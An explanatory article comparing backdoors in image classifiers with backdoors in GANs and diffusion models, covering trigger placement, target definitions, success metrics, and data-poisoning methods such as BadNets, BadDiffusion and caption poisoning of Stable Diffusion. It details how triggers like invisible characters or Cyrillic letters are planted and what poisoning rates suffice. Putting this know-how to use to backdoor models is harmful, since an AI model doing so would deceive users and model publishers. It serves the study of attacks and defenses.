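# How backdoors in image generators differ from backdoors in classifiers in their targets and measurement

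## Backdoors in classifiers and in image generators

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or other feature that an attacker chose in advance. On other inputs the model works as its users expect. The target is the output the attacker wants from triggered inputs. Research on backdoors began mostly with image classifiers, where the target is a wrong label. More recently, researchers have planted backdoors in image generators, which produce pictures from random noise or written descriptions. In a generator, the target may be a particular picture, an object, a style or a concept. Most of the differences between the two kinds of backdoor arise because a picture is harder to check than a label, which researchers can compare against a list.

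### The classifier attack

An image classifier computes a probability for each of K classes and labels the picture with the most probable one. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier by tampering with its training images, without changing its architecture. The attacker copies randomly chosen training images, stamps a trigger on each copy, such as a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and replaces the true label with the one the attacker wants. The attacker then adds the copies to the training set, and training proceeds mostly as usual, though some runs needed a different step size or batch size before the error would settle. Because training reduces error on whatever labels the data contain, the network learns the false labels along with the true ones.

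The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honestly trained network, and in some cases it fell slightly. At most 0.09% of triggered images failed to receive the attacker's label. Another version of the attack moved every triggered digit up by one, so that the target depended on the true class, and it mislabeled more than 99% of triggered images. The attack worked with a poisoning rate, meaning the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, of only 10%.

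A second set of experiments used photographs of U.S. traffic signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. Stop signs bearing a yellow square were misclassified as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. The rate was 94.2% with a picture of a bomb and 93.7% with a flower. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored networks. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

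### Two measures, both counts

Two numbers now describe nearly every attack of this kind. Write $f(x)$ for the label the model gives to image $x$, $y$ for the true label, $T(x)$ for the same image with the trigger added, and $y_t$ for the target label. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, define clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) as probabilities over clean test data:

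$$\text{CA} = P\,[\,f(x) = y\,]$$

$$\text{ASR} = P\,[\,f(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\,]$$

The condition $y \neq y_t$ excludes images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "cat", a triggered photograph of a cat that is classified as "cat" is not evidence of an attack. Without this condition, a perfectly accurate classifier with no backdoor would have an attack success rate of about 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

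Even with the condition in place, a model without a backdoor has an attack success rate above zero. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measures this baseline by training a model on clean labels only and then testing it on triggered images from one source class. The rate was 0.001 for trucks classified as deer and 0.061 for dogs classified as cats. An attack success rate of 6% would therefore be substantial evidence of a backdoor for the truck and deer pair, but no evidence of one for the dog and cat pair.

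A third count is useful when someone tries to repair the model. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defenses for classifiers, report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that still receive their original, correct label. Since one image cannot receive both the correct label and the target label, attack success rate and robust accuracy sum to at most 1, and any shortfall consists of images that landed in some other class. The benchmark also folds the effect of a defense into a single score. With $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ for the fall in attack success after the defense and $\Delta_{\text{CA}}$ for the fall in clean accuracy, the score is

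$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1\right)$$

Subtracting lost accuracy from removed attack success makes sense because accuracy and attack success are both shares of test images with a given label, though it is debatable whether a point of one should cancel a point of the other.

These measurements take little work. The dataset supplies the true label, the attack's definition supplies the target label, and the model outputs one of K labels, so a program can score an image by checking whether two labels are equal. This requires no threshold for similarity and no second model to evaluate the output. Two laboratories with the same classifier and the same test images will get the same number. That is a large part of why Wu and colleagues could run 11,492 pairings of attack and defense and compare the results.

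### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most current work on backdoored generators concerns diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing noise in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version on which many later systems build. Training starts by going the wrong way, from picture to noise. For a training image $x_0$ and a step number $t$ between 1 and $T$, the noisy version is

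$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise (an independent random number for every pixel value) and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ steps. With their settings the weight on the original image at the last step is below 1%, so almost nothing of the picture is left.

The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and its task is to estimate the noise that went in. Training minimizes the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate:

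$$\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right\|^2$$

To generate a new picture, the program draws pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards. At each step it subtracts a scaled portion of the estimated noise and, except at the very end, adds a little fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise. Each step has its own factor $\alpha_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to step $t$. Together they determine how much of $\hat\epsilon$ to subtract, $c_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The last step produces an image that resembles the training data but is not usually a copy of any of it.

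A model of this basic kind is unconditional, meaning that the user supplies no description. Different noise yields a different picture, but no picture is correct for a given draw of noise in the way that "truck" is the correct label for a photograph of a truck.

Text-to-image models add a means of steering. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, the openly released model that most of the backdoor studies attack. To save computation, the denoising happens in a compressed representation of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. The vectors then enter the denoising network through layers of cross-attention, which compute

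$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The query matrix $Q$ comes from the partly denoised image and has one row per image position. The key and value matrices $K$ and $V$ come from the prompt and have one row per token, and $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for each pair of image position and token. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that sum to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the token values. With a prompt about a cat and a bird, the positions where the cat is taking shape put much of their weight on the token "cat".

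*A-STAR* (2023) describes a complete run as encoding the prompt, drawing a random latent, running the $T$ denoising steps and decoding the result. The prompt acts at every denoising step, so an attacker who can alter what a single token contributes can influence the picture from its first rough layout to its last details.

### Where the trigger can sit

In a classifier attack the trigger sits in the image, since a classifier has no other input. A generator offers more places.

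An attacker can put the trigger in the starting noise. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) presents an attack of this kind, called BadDiffusion, on unconditional models. A clean run starts from noise centered on zero, while a triggered run starts from the same kind of noise centered on a trigger image. In one prominent example, the model generates celebrity faces, the trigger is a pair of eyeglasses, and the target is a specific picture of a cat. When the eyeglasses are added to the noise, the model produces that picture regardless of the rest of the noise. The attacker alters the training data and the training loss but leaves the sampling procedure unchanged.

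In text-to-image models, the prompt is the more natural place for a trigger. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) test their defense against a fair sample of the triggers attackers have used. One is a zero-width space, which is invisible on screen. Another is the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks just like the Latin one. Others are ordinary phrases such as "beautiful cat" and "cool car", or the sentence "I like this photo." A human reader won't notice the odd characters, but a program that inspects character codes will detect them immediately. Neither the reader nor the program will notice anything unusual about the ordinary phrases, but an innocent user may type one by accident and set off the backdoor.

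Many generators also accept an image as input, and the trigger can be placed there. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) hides it as an invisible watermark in the picture the user wants to edit. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) attacks ControlNet, an add-on network that guides generation with, for example, a map of the edges the picture should have, and puts the trigger in that map. In *Gungnir* (2025), the trigger is the artistic style of the input image, so the image has no added mark.

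The trigger's location affects who can set off the backdoor. Anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign, type a trigger phrase, or share a prompt containing it for others to paste. A trigger in the starting noise is harder to use because the software normally generates that noise itself. The attacker needs control over that part of the program, or an application that lets outsiders supply the starting image.

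### The downloaded model

Gu and colleagues described two ways a user can end up with a backdoored classifier. The user either pays someone else to train it or downloads a trained model from a public repository and adapts it. In both cases, the user tests the model on held-out images and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a required level. The test contains no triggered images, because the user does not know the trigger or even that there is one, so a model with a well-made backdoor passes.

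Adapting a backdoored classifier to a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored U.S. traffic sign network on Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

Chou and colleagues apply the same scenario to image generators. The user downloads a diffusion model and, with no labels for computing accuracy, measures image quality instead, for example with FID, a statistic that compares features of generated images with features of real ones. If the score is about as good as the publisher advertised, the user keeps the model. The attacker thus has two goals, which the diffusion literature calls utility and specificity. Utility is how well the model still works on inputs without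 the trigger. Specificity is how reliably triggered inputs produce the target, unlike in statistics, where the term means the true-negative rate.

Chou and colleagues point to models such as Waifu Diffusion, which a third party made by further training Stable Diffusion, and argue that an attacker could publish a backdoored derivative just as easily. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, add that open platforms such as Hugging Face make manipulated models easy to spread, and that large training sets collected from open sources may contain poisoned examples. These arguments show that an attacker could distribute a backdoored model, but they don't show that anyone has done so. The possibility still affects the choice of defenses. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, observe that any method that needs the training data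 is impractical for a third-party model of unknown origin, which is usually what people download.

### Four questions that a label used to answer

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare the two kinds of attack in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models. An attack on a classifier aims at one of a limited set of labels, whereas an attack on a generator may, for example, swap an object, change a style or paste a patch into the picture. They conclude that findings about classifiers may not carry over to generators, and that defenses built for classifiers cannot be applied directly. The second claim is strong and needs testing. Even if it proves wrong, the difference in targets reopens several questions that were easy to settle for classifiers.

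A backdoor in a classifier targets one label from a list, while a backdoor in an image generator may target one exact image or any image containing a dog, which are different attacks. When the target is a subject such as "a dog" or a style such as "in the manner of Picasso", an equality test can't determine whether the attack succeeded, so a person or another model has to judge the image. Accuracy can't measure whether a backdoored generator is still useful, because neither a noise sample nor a prompt has a single correct image. A wrong label can go unnoticed inside a larger system, but the person who requested an image usually sees it, and someone who asked for a face and got a cat will know that something is wrong.

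## What counts as the target

A classifier's target is a single label for each triggered image, even in the digit-shifting attack of Gu and colleagues, where that label depends on the true class. A generator's target is a set of images, since an attacker who wants a cat will accept any of countless pictures of cats. If the attacker also cares how often each kind of picture appears, the target is a probability distribution over images. If the model takes a prompt, the set can depend on the prompt. For example, an attack that replaces dogs with cats should produce a cat on a bench for "a dog on a bench" and a cat on a beach for "a dog on a beach". In general, the target is a rule that assigns to each prompt $y$ a set $A(y)$ of images that would satisfy the attacker. A fixed picture is the simplest case, where $A(y)$ has the same single member for every prompt.

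### One image or a distribution

The distinction between a target image and a target distribution predates the attacks on diffusion models and appears in work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier family of image generators. A GAN's generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image in a single pass. It learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real, while the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones.

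In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in GANs and in autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it. For the autoencoder, the trigger was a colored square in a corner of the input, and the target was either a fixed image or the inverse of the input image. When the target is the inverse, each input has its own correct output, but a program can still compute that output and compare it with what the model produced.

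For the GAN, the attacker sets the last number in the noise vector to −100, far outside the range of ordinary sampling. The target can again be a fixed image, or it can be a distribution. To plant a distribution, Salem and colleagues trained the generator against two discriminators. One compared the output from clean noise with real images from the original data, and the other compared the output from triggered noise with images from the target distribution. The target distributions in their experiments were all parts of the original data: the digits 0 to 4 from a set of all ten digits, three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the female faces among photographs of celebrities. A clean model could have produced any of these pictures, so the trigger changed only which of them the generator produced.

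Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, made the distribution the general case. Let $P_{\text{sample}}$ be the distribution of ordinary noise vectors and $P_{\text{data}}$ the distribution of images the generator should produce. The attacker chooses two more, $P_{\text{trigger}}$ over noise vectors and $P_{\text{target}}$ over images, and wants a generator $G^*$ that satisfies

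$$G^*(Z^*) \sim P_{\text{target}} \ \text{ for } Z^* \sim P_{\text{trigger}}, \qquad G^*(Z) \sim P_{\text{data}} \ \text{ for } Z \sim P_{\text{sample}}$$

A fixed image is the special case in which the target distribution $P_{\text{target}}$ puts all its probability on one picture. Most of the experiments in "The Devil is in the GAN" used a fixed image. One was an icon of a devil's face, chosen because it looks nothing like the training images, and another was a stop sign hidden in StyleGAN, a large generator of human faces. The paper also describes an experiment with a range of target images, in which a generator of handwritten digits was trained to draw various items of clothing when it received triggered noise.

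A GAN's generator produces one image per noise vector, so a single trigger vector can produce only one picture. Rawat and colleagues state as a necessary condition that the trigger distribution must contain at least as many vectors as the target distribution contains images. For the clothing experiment, they used an infinite family of trigger vectors, each with zeros in the first 50 positions and random numbers in the other 50. Classifier attacks don't have this constraint, because any number of triggered inputs can share one label.

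Rawat and colleagues also ask whether the target overlaps with the generator's normal output. If a generator of dinosaur cartoons produces offensive images when triggered, its target is outside its normal range. If a generator of de-biased data produces output that disfavors a disadvantaged group when triggered, its target may be within that range. One target image is enough to show that something is wrong only when there is no overlap.

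Chen, Song and Li, in *TrojDiff*, brought these distinctions to unconditional diffusion models. They write $q(x)$ for the distribution of clean images and $\tilde q(x)$ for the distribution that triggered noise should produce, and they define three attacks:

- In-D2D: $\tilde q(x) = q(x \mid \hat y)$, where $\hat y$ is a class the model already generates. For a model of CIFAR-10 they chose horses.
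- Out-D2D: $\tilde q(x) = q(x \mid \hat y)$, where $\hat y$ is a class from outside the training data. The same model had to produce handwritten eights.
- D2I: $\tilde q(x) = x_{\text{target}}$, a single image. They used a picture of Mickey Mouse.

The horse target requires no new pictures, because the attacker trains the model to generate the horses already in the training set from triggered noise as well. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a clean model should generate a horse about one time in ten. One horse from triggered noise is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, though a hundred in a row would be hard to explain without one. Even one handwritten eight would be suspicious, because CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles.

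### Changing part of a picture

Prompts also make partial targets possible, in which the attacker changes one part of the user's request and leaves the rest alone. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) built both a whole-output attack and a partial one by altering only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. Their target prompt attack replaces the user's entire description with a hidden one. For example, a single Cyrillic "о" in a prompt about boats on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley. Their target attribute attack replaces only the word that contains the trigger, which adds a style, attribute or object to the picture and keeps the rest of the description. Even the target prompt attack fixes a description rather than an image, so the pictures of Astley still vary with the noise.

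In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) backdoored Stable Diffusion's denoising network with three kinds of partial target, using a zero-width space as the trigger. A patch target added a small picture, such as a line drawing of a smiling face, to the upper left corner of the requested image. With an object target, the prompt "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella" produced a cat in the umbrella. A style target turned the image into a black-and-white photograph, a watercolor or an oil painting.

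The object target was a meaning rather than a word. Zhai and colleagues selected their training captions by the words "dog", "dogs", "cat" and "cats". The word "puppy" did not appear in training, yet a triggered prompt with "puppy" produced a kitten. A classifier's target label cannot extend like this. The researchers also used the cross-attention weights for the prompt "A dog runs across the field" to plot where the trigger acts in the picture. With the patch target, the trigger's weight fell on the patch. With the cat target, it fell on the nose, whiskers and ears, which distinguish a cat from a dog, and with the style target it spread over the whole image.

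A target can also be a relation between things. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) includes an action target, in which the model renders the verb "pointing" in the prompt as an action that brings two separate figures or objects into physical contact. The attack has to change what happens in the picture, but it doesn't have to add or remove anything.

The loosest targets are abstract concepts. In *UFID*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) give the example of erotic images, where any image of that kind counts as the target. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) makes such a target definite enough to train on by building pairs of prompts, each consisting of a harmless description and a version that adds nudity or violence. The difference between the two prompts defines the concept. Such attacks can be hard to confine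 to the intended prompts. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) poisoned models so that a harmless prompt such as "a photo of a cat" produced unsafe images, and found that the effect spread to other prompts with similar meanings.

### One objective for five types

Lin and colleagues sort the targets in their benchmark into five types, which they call ImageFix, ImagePatch, ObjectAdd, ObjectRep and StyleAdd. They also propose a single training objective that covers all of them. Let $M(y, \epsilon)$ be the picture that the clean model makes from prompt $y$ and starting noise $\epsilon$, and let $\hat M$ be the backdoored model. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker minimizes

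$$\alpha L_{\text{text}} + \beta L_{\text{noise}} + \gamma L_{\text{utility}}$$

with the three terms

$$L_{\text{text}} = \sum \left\| \hat M(\tau_{\text{tr}}(y), \epsilon) - \pi\big(M(\tau_{\text{tar}}(y), \epsilon)\big) \right\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{noise}} = \sum \left\| \hat M(y, \sigma_{\text{tr}}(\epsilon)) - \pi\big(M(y, \sigma_{\text{tar}}(\epsilon))\big) \right\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{utility}} = \sum \left\| \hat M(y, \epsilon) - M(y, \epsilon) \right\|^2$$

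The function $\tau_{\text{tr}}$ inserts the trigger into the prompt, and $\tau_{\text{tar}}$ rewrites the prompt to describe what the attacker wants. The clean model generates a picture from the rewritten prompt, and $\pi$ may edit that picture using images the attacker supplies. The text term is small when the backdoored model's output for the triggered prompt matches the resulting picture. The noise term measures the same match when the trigger is in the starting noise. The utility term penalizes any difference between the two models on clean input.

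The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ determine the kind of attack. An attack on an unconditional model leaves the prompt empty and sets $\alpha = 0$. Zhai and colleagues put no trigger in the noise, so they set $\beta = 0$ and weight the other two terms equally.

For the prompt "a dog on a bench", the five types differ in how the attacker rewrites the prompt and edits the clean model's picture:

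| Target type | Rewritten prompt | Edit to the clean model's picture |
|---|---|---|
| ImageFix | any | replace it with the attacker's image |
| ImagePatch | a dog on a bench | paste or blend in the attacker's pattern |
| ObjectAdd | a dog and a zebra on a bench | none |
| ObjectRep | a cat on a bench | none |
| StyleAdd | a dog on a bench, black and white photo | none |

For the last three types, the clean model's output defines success. For example, its image of a cat on a bench serves as the target, so nobody has to specify what one looks like. This is convenient for training, but it ties the target to the way one particular model draws a cat.

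The formula describes these attacks only loosely. It compares finished pictures, whereas Struppek and colleagues compare the outputs of two text encoders, and Zhai and colleagues, for objects and styles, compare two noise estimates at a given denoising step. The list of types also has gaps. Lin and colleagues classify *TrojDiff* as ImageFix, which fits its Mickey Mouse target but not the horses or the handwritten eights, and they have no type for actions or abstract concepts. They also classify the target prompt attack as ObjectRep, although it overwrites the entire description. In their tests, it produced the cat and lost most of the rest of the prompt.

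### The double demand

Overwriting and partial change differ in how many conditions an image has to meet. For a partial target, the acceptable set is an intersection:

$$A(y) = H \cap K(y)$$

Here $H$ contains the images that show the target, and $K(y)$ contains those that keep everything else the prompt requested. If the target is a cat in place of a dog, the attack can fail on the prompt "a dog on a bench" because the image still shows a dog or because it shows a cat with no bench. A whole-output target has only the condition $H$. The same is true of a classifier's target label, such as "speed-limit sign" for a stop sign, because the label has no other part that could be wrong.

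"Everything else" is ambiguous. The training objective uses the same noise $\epsilon$ for both models, so it pulls the backdoored model toward one particular picture, with the same bench that the clean model would have drawn beside the cat. The benchmark's preservation success rate (PSR) requires only that the remaining content of the prompt appear in the picture, so any bench counts. This weaker condition seems closer to what an attacker needs, since a user normally sees one picture and has no clean version to compare it with.

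Partial targets can be easier to plant than full ones, despite the double demand. Chen, Jeong and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 3, which reads each prompt through three separate text encoders. Overwriting the whole prompt succeeded 70% of the time when they altered two encoders and 98% when they altered all three. Swapping an object succeeded every time with one altered encoder, and adding a style succeeded every time with two. A plausible reason is that an untouched encoder keeps supplying the user's original description, which hinders an attack that has to erase the description but helps one that has to preserve most of it.

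Action targets needed two altered encoders and still reached only 76% success, and altering the third did not help. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a classifier trained for the purpose scored objects and styles, while a model that answers questions about images scored whole prompts and actions. The success rates measure only whether the target appeared, so they test $H$ but not $K(y)$.

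### Where the definition strains

Some prompts already request the target. If a backdoor turns dogs into cats, the prompt "cat on a bench" with the trigger added should produce a cat on a bench, as it would in a clean model. The rewriting function changes nothing here, $\tau_{\text{tar}}(y) = y$, so the image provides no evidence of the backdoor. A researcher can drop such prompts, just as the condition $y \neq y_t$ drops target-class images for a classifier. Other prompts overlap with the target only in part. If the prompt is "a dog and a cat", a researcher has to check whether the dog is missing, because a clean model would also produce a cat.

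A related difficulty arises when the clean model often produces the target without a trigger. A prompt for a portrait of a seventeenth-century merchant, for example, may well produce something like an oil painting. If oil painting is the attacker's style, many clean outputs already lie in the target set $H$, just as about a tenth of a clean CIFAR-10 model's pictures are horses. An output in $H$ is then not enough to show that the backdoor acted. Identifying it requires sampling outputs for both triggered and clean inputs and comparing how often they fall in $H$.

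Targets can also contradict the prompt. If the prompt asks for a dog on a bench, replacing the dog with a cat contradicts it, while adding a cat does not. A picture with both animals is therefore a success only if the attacker wanted to add a cat. Lin and colleagues suspect that targets that don't conflict with the prompt are easier to plant. In their benchmark, the method of Zhai and colleagues added a patch to nearly every triggered image and a black-and-white style to about nine in ten, but turned dogs into cats in only about four in ten.

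The perfect object swaps on Stable Diffusion 3 are evidence against a general rule, but they may not be a fair test of it. The trigger in those experiments is a Cyrillic "о" inside the word "dog", so the encoders that the attack left unmodified may no longer recognize the word. That would leave little in the prompt that conflicts with generating a cat.

A style can also conflict with the prompt. For example, a black-and-white photograph of a red bus cannot show that the bus is red. Lin and colleagues therefore don't require the image to preserve descriptions related to the target, such as colors, so what counts as "the rest" of a prompt depends on the target.

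A target is hardest to define when it is a concept with no agreed boundary, such as "offensive". In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people from different demographic groups gave generated images two scores from 0 to 4, one for how harmful or offensive they found the image and one for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) collected ratings from 30 groups that combined age, gender and ethnicity. The groups differed in how severe they judged violations to be, and the raters as a whole judged differently from experts in safety policy. Raters disagreed more about images that involved bias than about violent or sexual ones. Nudity and violence are therefore more workable targets than bias, but researchers still have to choose the raters and the cutoff before they can measure an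 attack's success rate. Defining the concept by a word inserted into a prompt gives the attacker a definite target to train on, but it only postpones that choice, because people still have to judge whether the resulting picture is offensive.

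## Applying the classifier attack to a diffusion model

Backdoors in classifiers and image generators could differ because the models differ or because the attack methods do. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by changing training images and labels, while most early attacks on diffusion models also changed the training procedure. Determining how much of the difference comes from the model requires applying the classifier attack to a diffusion model.

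### Why the first attacks changed the training

BadDiffusion, the attack by Chou and colleagues, puts its trigger in the starting noise of an unconditional model. The training set contains only images, and the training program draws the noise, always centered on zero. An attacker therefore cannot add a training example that pairs triggered noise with a target image. Adding copies of the target image, a picture of a cat, would only make the model occasionally generate the cat from ordinary noise.

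Chou and colleagues therefore define a second noising process, which applies only to poisoned examples. The ordinary process mixes a training image with noise. The second one mixes three things, the target image, a triggered image $r$ and noise:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_{\text{target}} + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $r$ is a clean training image with the trigger covering some of its pixels. As $t$ grows, the weight on the target falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the weight on $r$ rises by the same amount. The process begins at the target and ends at noise centered on $r$. A network that learns to reverse this process turns noise plus the trigger into the target. The uncovered part of $r$ varies between training examples while the trigger stays the same, and at generation time the attacker adds only the trigger to the noise.

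The training loss has one case for each process:

$$L = \begin{cases} \left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right\|^2 & \text{for a clean example} \\[4pt] \left\|\epsilon + k_t\,r - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, t)\right\|^2 & \text{for a poisoned example} \end{cases}$$

The clean case is the ordinary diffusion loss, and it keeps the model useful. In the poisoned case the network sees $x'_t$, and the correct answer is no longer the noise alone but the noise plus a multiple of the triggered image, with

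$$k_t = \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}$$

The extra term lets the attack work with an unmodified sampler. At each step, the standard sampler subtracts $c_t$ times the network's noise estimate, where $c_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Multiplying $c_t$ by $k_t r$ gives $(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r$, which is exactly the portion of $r$ that must be removed at that step. Because the network overstates the noise by $k_t r$, the sampler gradually removes the triggered image. The coefficient $k_t$ simplifies to $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/(1+\sqrt{\alpha_t})$, which is about half of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ because $\alpha_t$ is close to 1. The network therefore learns to overstate the noise by roughly half of $r$ at the noisiest steps and by almost nothing at the last steps.

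BadNets uses the same loss for poisoned and clean examples, so the whole attack is in the data and anyone can run the training. BadDiffusion needs training code that identifies the poisoned examples and computes their loss differently, so it works for an attacker who publishes a finished model but not for one who can only slip pictures into a public dataset. Chou and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the data was enough to plant the backdoor, and that it could be added to a clean model with a few epochs of further training. They also found that the triggered outputs closely matched the target image, as measured by pixel error.

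Putting the trigger in the noise requires altering the loss, but attacks on diffusion models don't always require this. ControlNet, for example, trains on images paired with guiding inputs. In *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*, the attacker poisons both the image and the guiding input in such pairs, and takes no part in the training. Similarly, according to *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), early poisoning attacks on text-to-image models paired captions containing a trigger with images that didn't fit them, although the mismatch makes such pairs easier to detect and filter out.

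### Poisoning only images and captions

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* whether an attacker can backdoor a diffusion model as easily as Gu and colleagues backdoored a classifier. They reviewed five earlier attacks and found that all of them altered the training objective. They counted the three with triggers in the noise as also altering the sampling process, because a triggered run starts from shifted noise.

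Their own attack copies BadNets. For one set of experiments, they further trained Stable Diffusion on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, with captions of the form "A photo of a [class name]". They chose the garbage truck as the target class. They stamped a small black-and-white square on a share of the images from the other nine classes only, and changed the captions of those images to "A photo of a garbage truck". They then trained the model with the ordinary diffusion loss.

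They generated 1,000 images from the prompt "A photo of a garbage truck" and sorted them into four groups by whether they contained the square and whether they matched the prompt. One classifier classified the content, and another detected the square with 99.5% accuracy. The table gives the results at a poisoning rate of 10%. Its middle column shows the make-up of the training images with the garbage truck caption, calculated from Pan and colleagues' formula assuming ten classes of equal size.

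| Group | Training images with the target caption | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Square, wrong content | about 47% | 54.0% |
| Square, garbage truck | 0% | 19.4% |
| No square, wrong content | 0% | 0.5% |
| No square, garbage truck | about 53% | 26.1% |

The same classifiers detected the square in only 0.2% of images from a Stable Diffusion model trained on clean data. For prompts naming other classes, the backdoored model's images were about as good as a clean model's.

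Pan and colleagues count an image as an adversarial outcome if its content is wrong or if it contains the square, which makes the total about 74%. The content is wrong in 54.5% of images, not much above the 47% of training images that were already wrong, so the model mostly reproduced the false captions at about the rate it had seen them. The 19.4% that show a garbage truck with the square are more surprising, because the training set contained no such image. The model had learned to associate the truck and the square with the caption separately, and it combined them.

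### More triggers out than in

Altogether, 73.4% of the generated images contained the square, compared with about 47% of the training images with that caption. Pan and colleagues call this increase trigger amplification. The 47% is the right baseline, and it makes the increase about 1.6-fold. Comparing 73.4% with the 10% poisoning rate would make the increase look more than sevenfold. For Caltech15, a set of 15 classes with 200 images each, the same calculation gives a baseline of 58%, and the observed share was 94%.

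Part of the increase probably comes from guidance, a sampling setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes images with a given caption from images in general, and here the square appears with only one caption. Consistent with this, Pan and colleagues found more amplification at higher guidance weights, though the poisoning rate had a larger effect. On a CIFAR-10 model, a sampler that adds more randomness produced fewer images with both the trigger and the wrong content. The trigger rate therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings, whereas a classifier's attack success rate involves no such settings.

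The mix of triggered images also changes with the poisoning rate. At 1%, most of the images with the square were proper garbage trucks, but from 5% upward, most had the wrong content. Between 5% and 10%, the proper trucks' share of these images fell from 33% to 26%, and the corresponding share on Caltech15 fell from 42% to 26%. Pan and colleagues call the change a phase transition, but they tested only four poisoning rates (1%, 2%, 5% and 10%), too few to tell whether the transition is sharp or gradual.

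Pan and colleagues found further support for the shift by training one classifier on the poisoned ImageNette data and another on images generated by the poisoned diffusion model, then measuring the usual attack success rate on both. At 1% poisoning, the rate was 87.1% for the first classifier and 0.65% for the second. The low second rate would be expected if the squares in the generated data are mostly on correctly labeled pictures, because training on those pictures would do little to link the square to the wrong class. At 5% poisoning, when the generated pictures are more often wrong, the second classifier's rate rose to 55.6%. The effect was weaker on Caltech15 with a faint Hello Kitty pattern as the trigger, where the second classifier's rate was 47.7% even at 1% poisoning.

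With BadNets, poisoning one percent of the images was enough to give an ordinary classifier a strong backdoor, but at that rate the diffusion model mostly drew garbage trucks with a square added. Pan and colleagues conclude that diffusion models usually need a higher poisoning rate.

### The trigger changes sides

BadNets and the experiment of Pan and colleagues use the same kind of poisoned data, which ties the square to the target label. The BadNets classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, $P(\text{label} \mid \text{image})$, so it returns the target label when the attacker puts the square on an input image. The generator follows the same association in the opposite direction, because it learns the probability of an image given a caption, $P(\text{image} \mid \text{caption})$. When a user types the target caption, it returns an image with the square on it.

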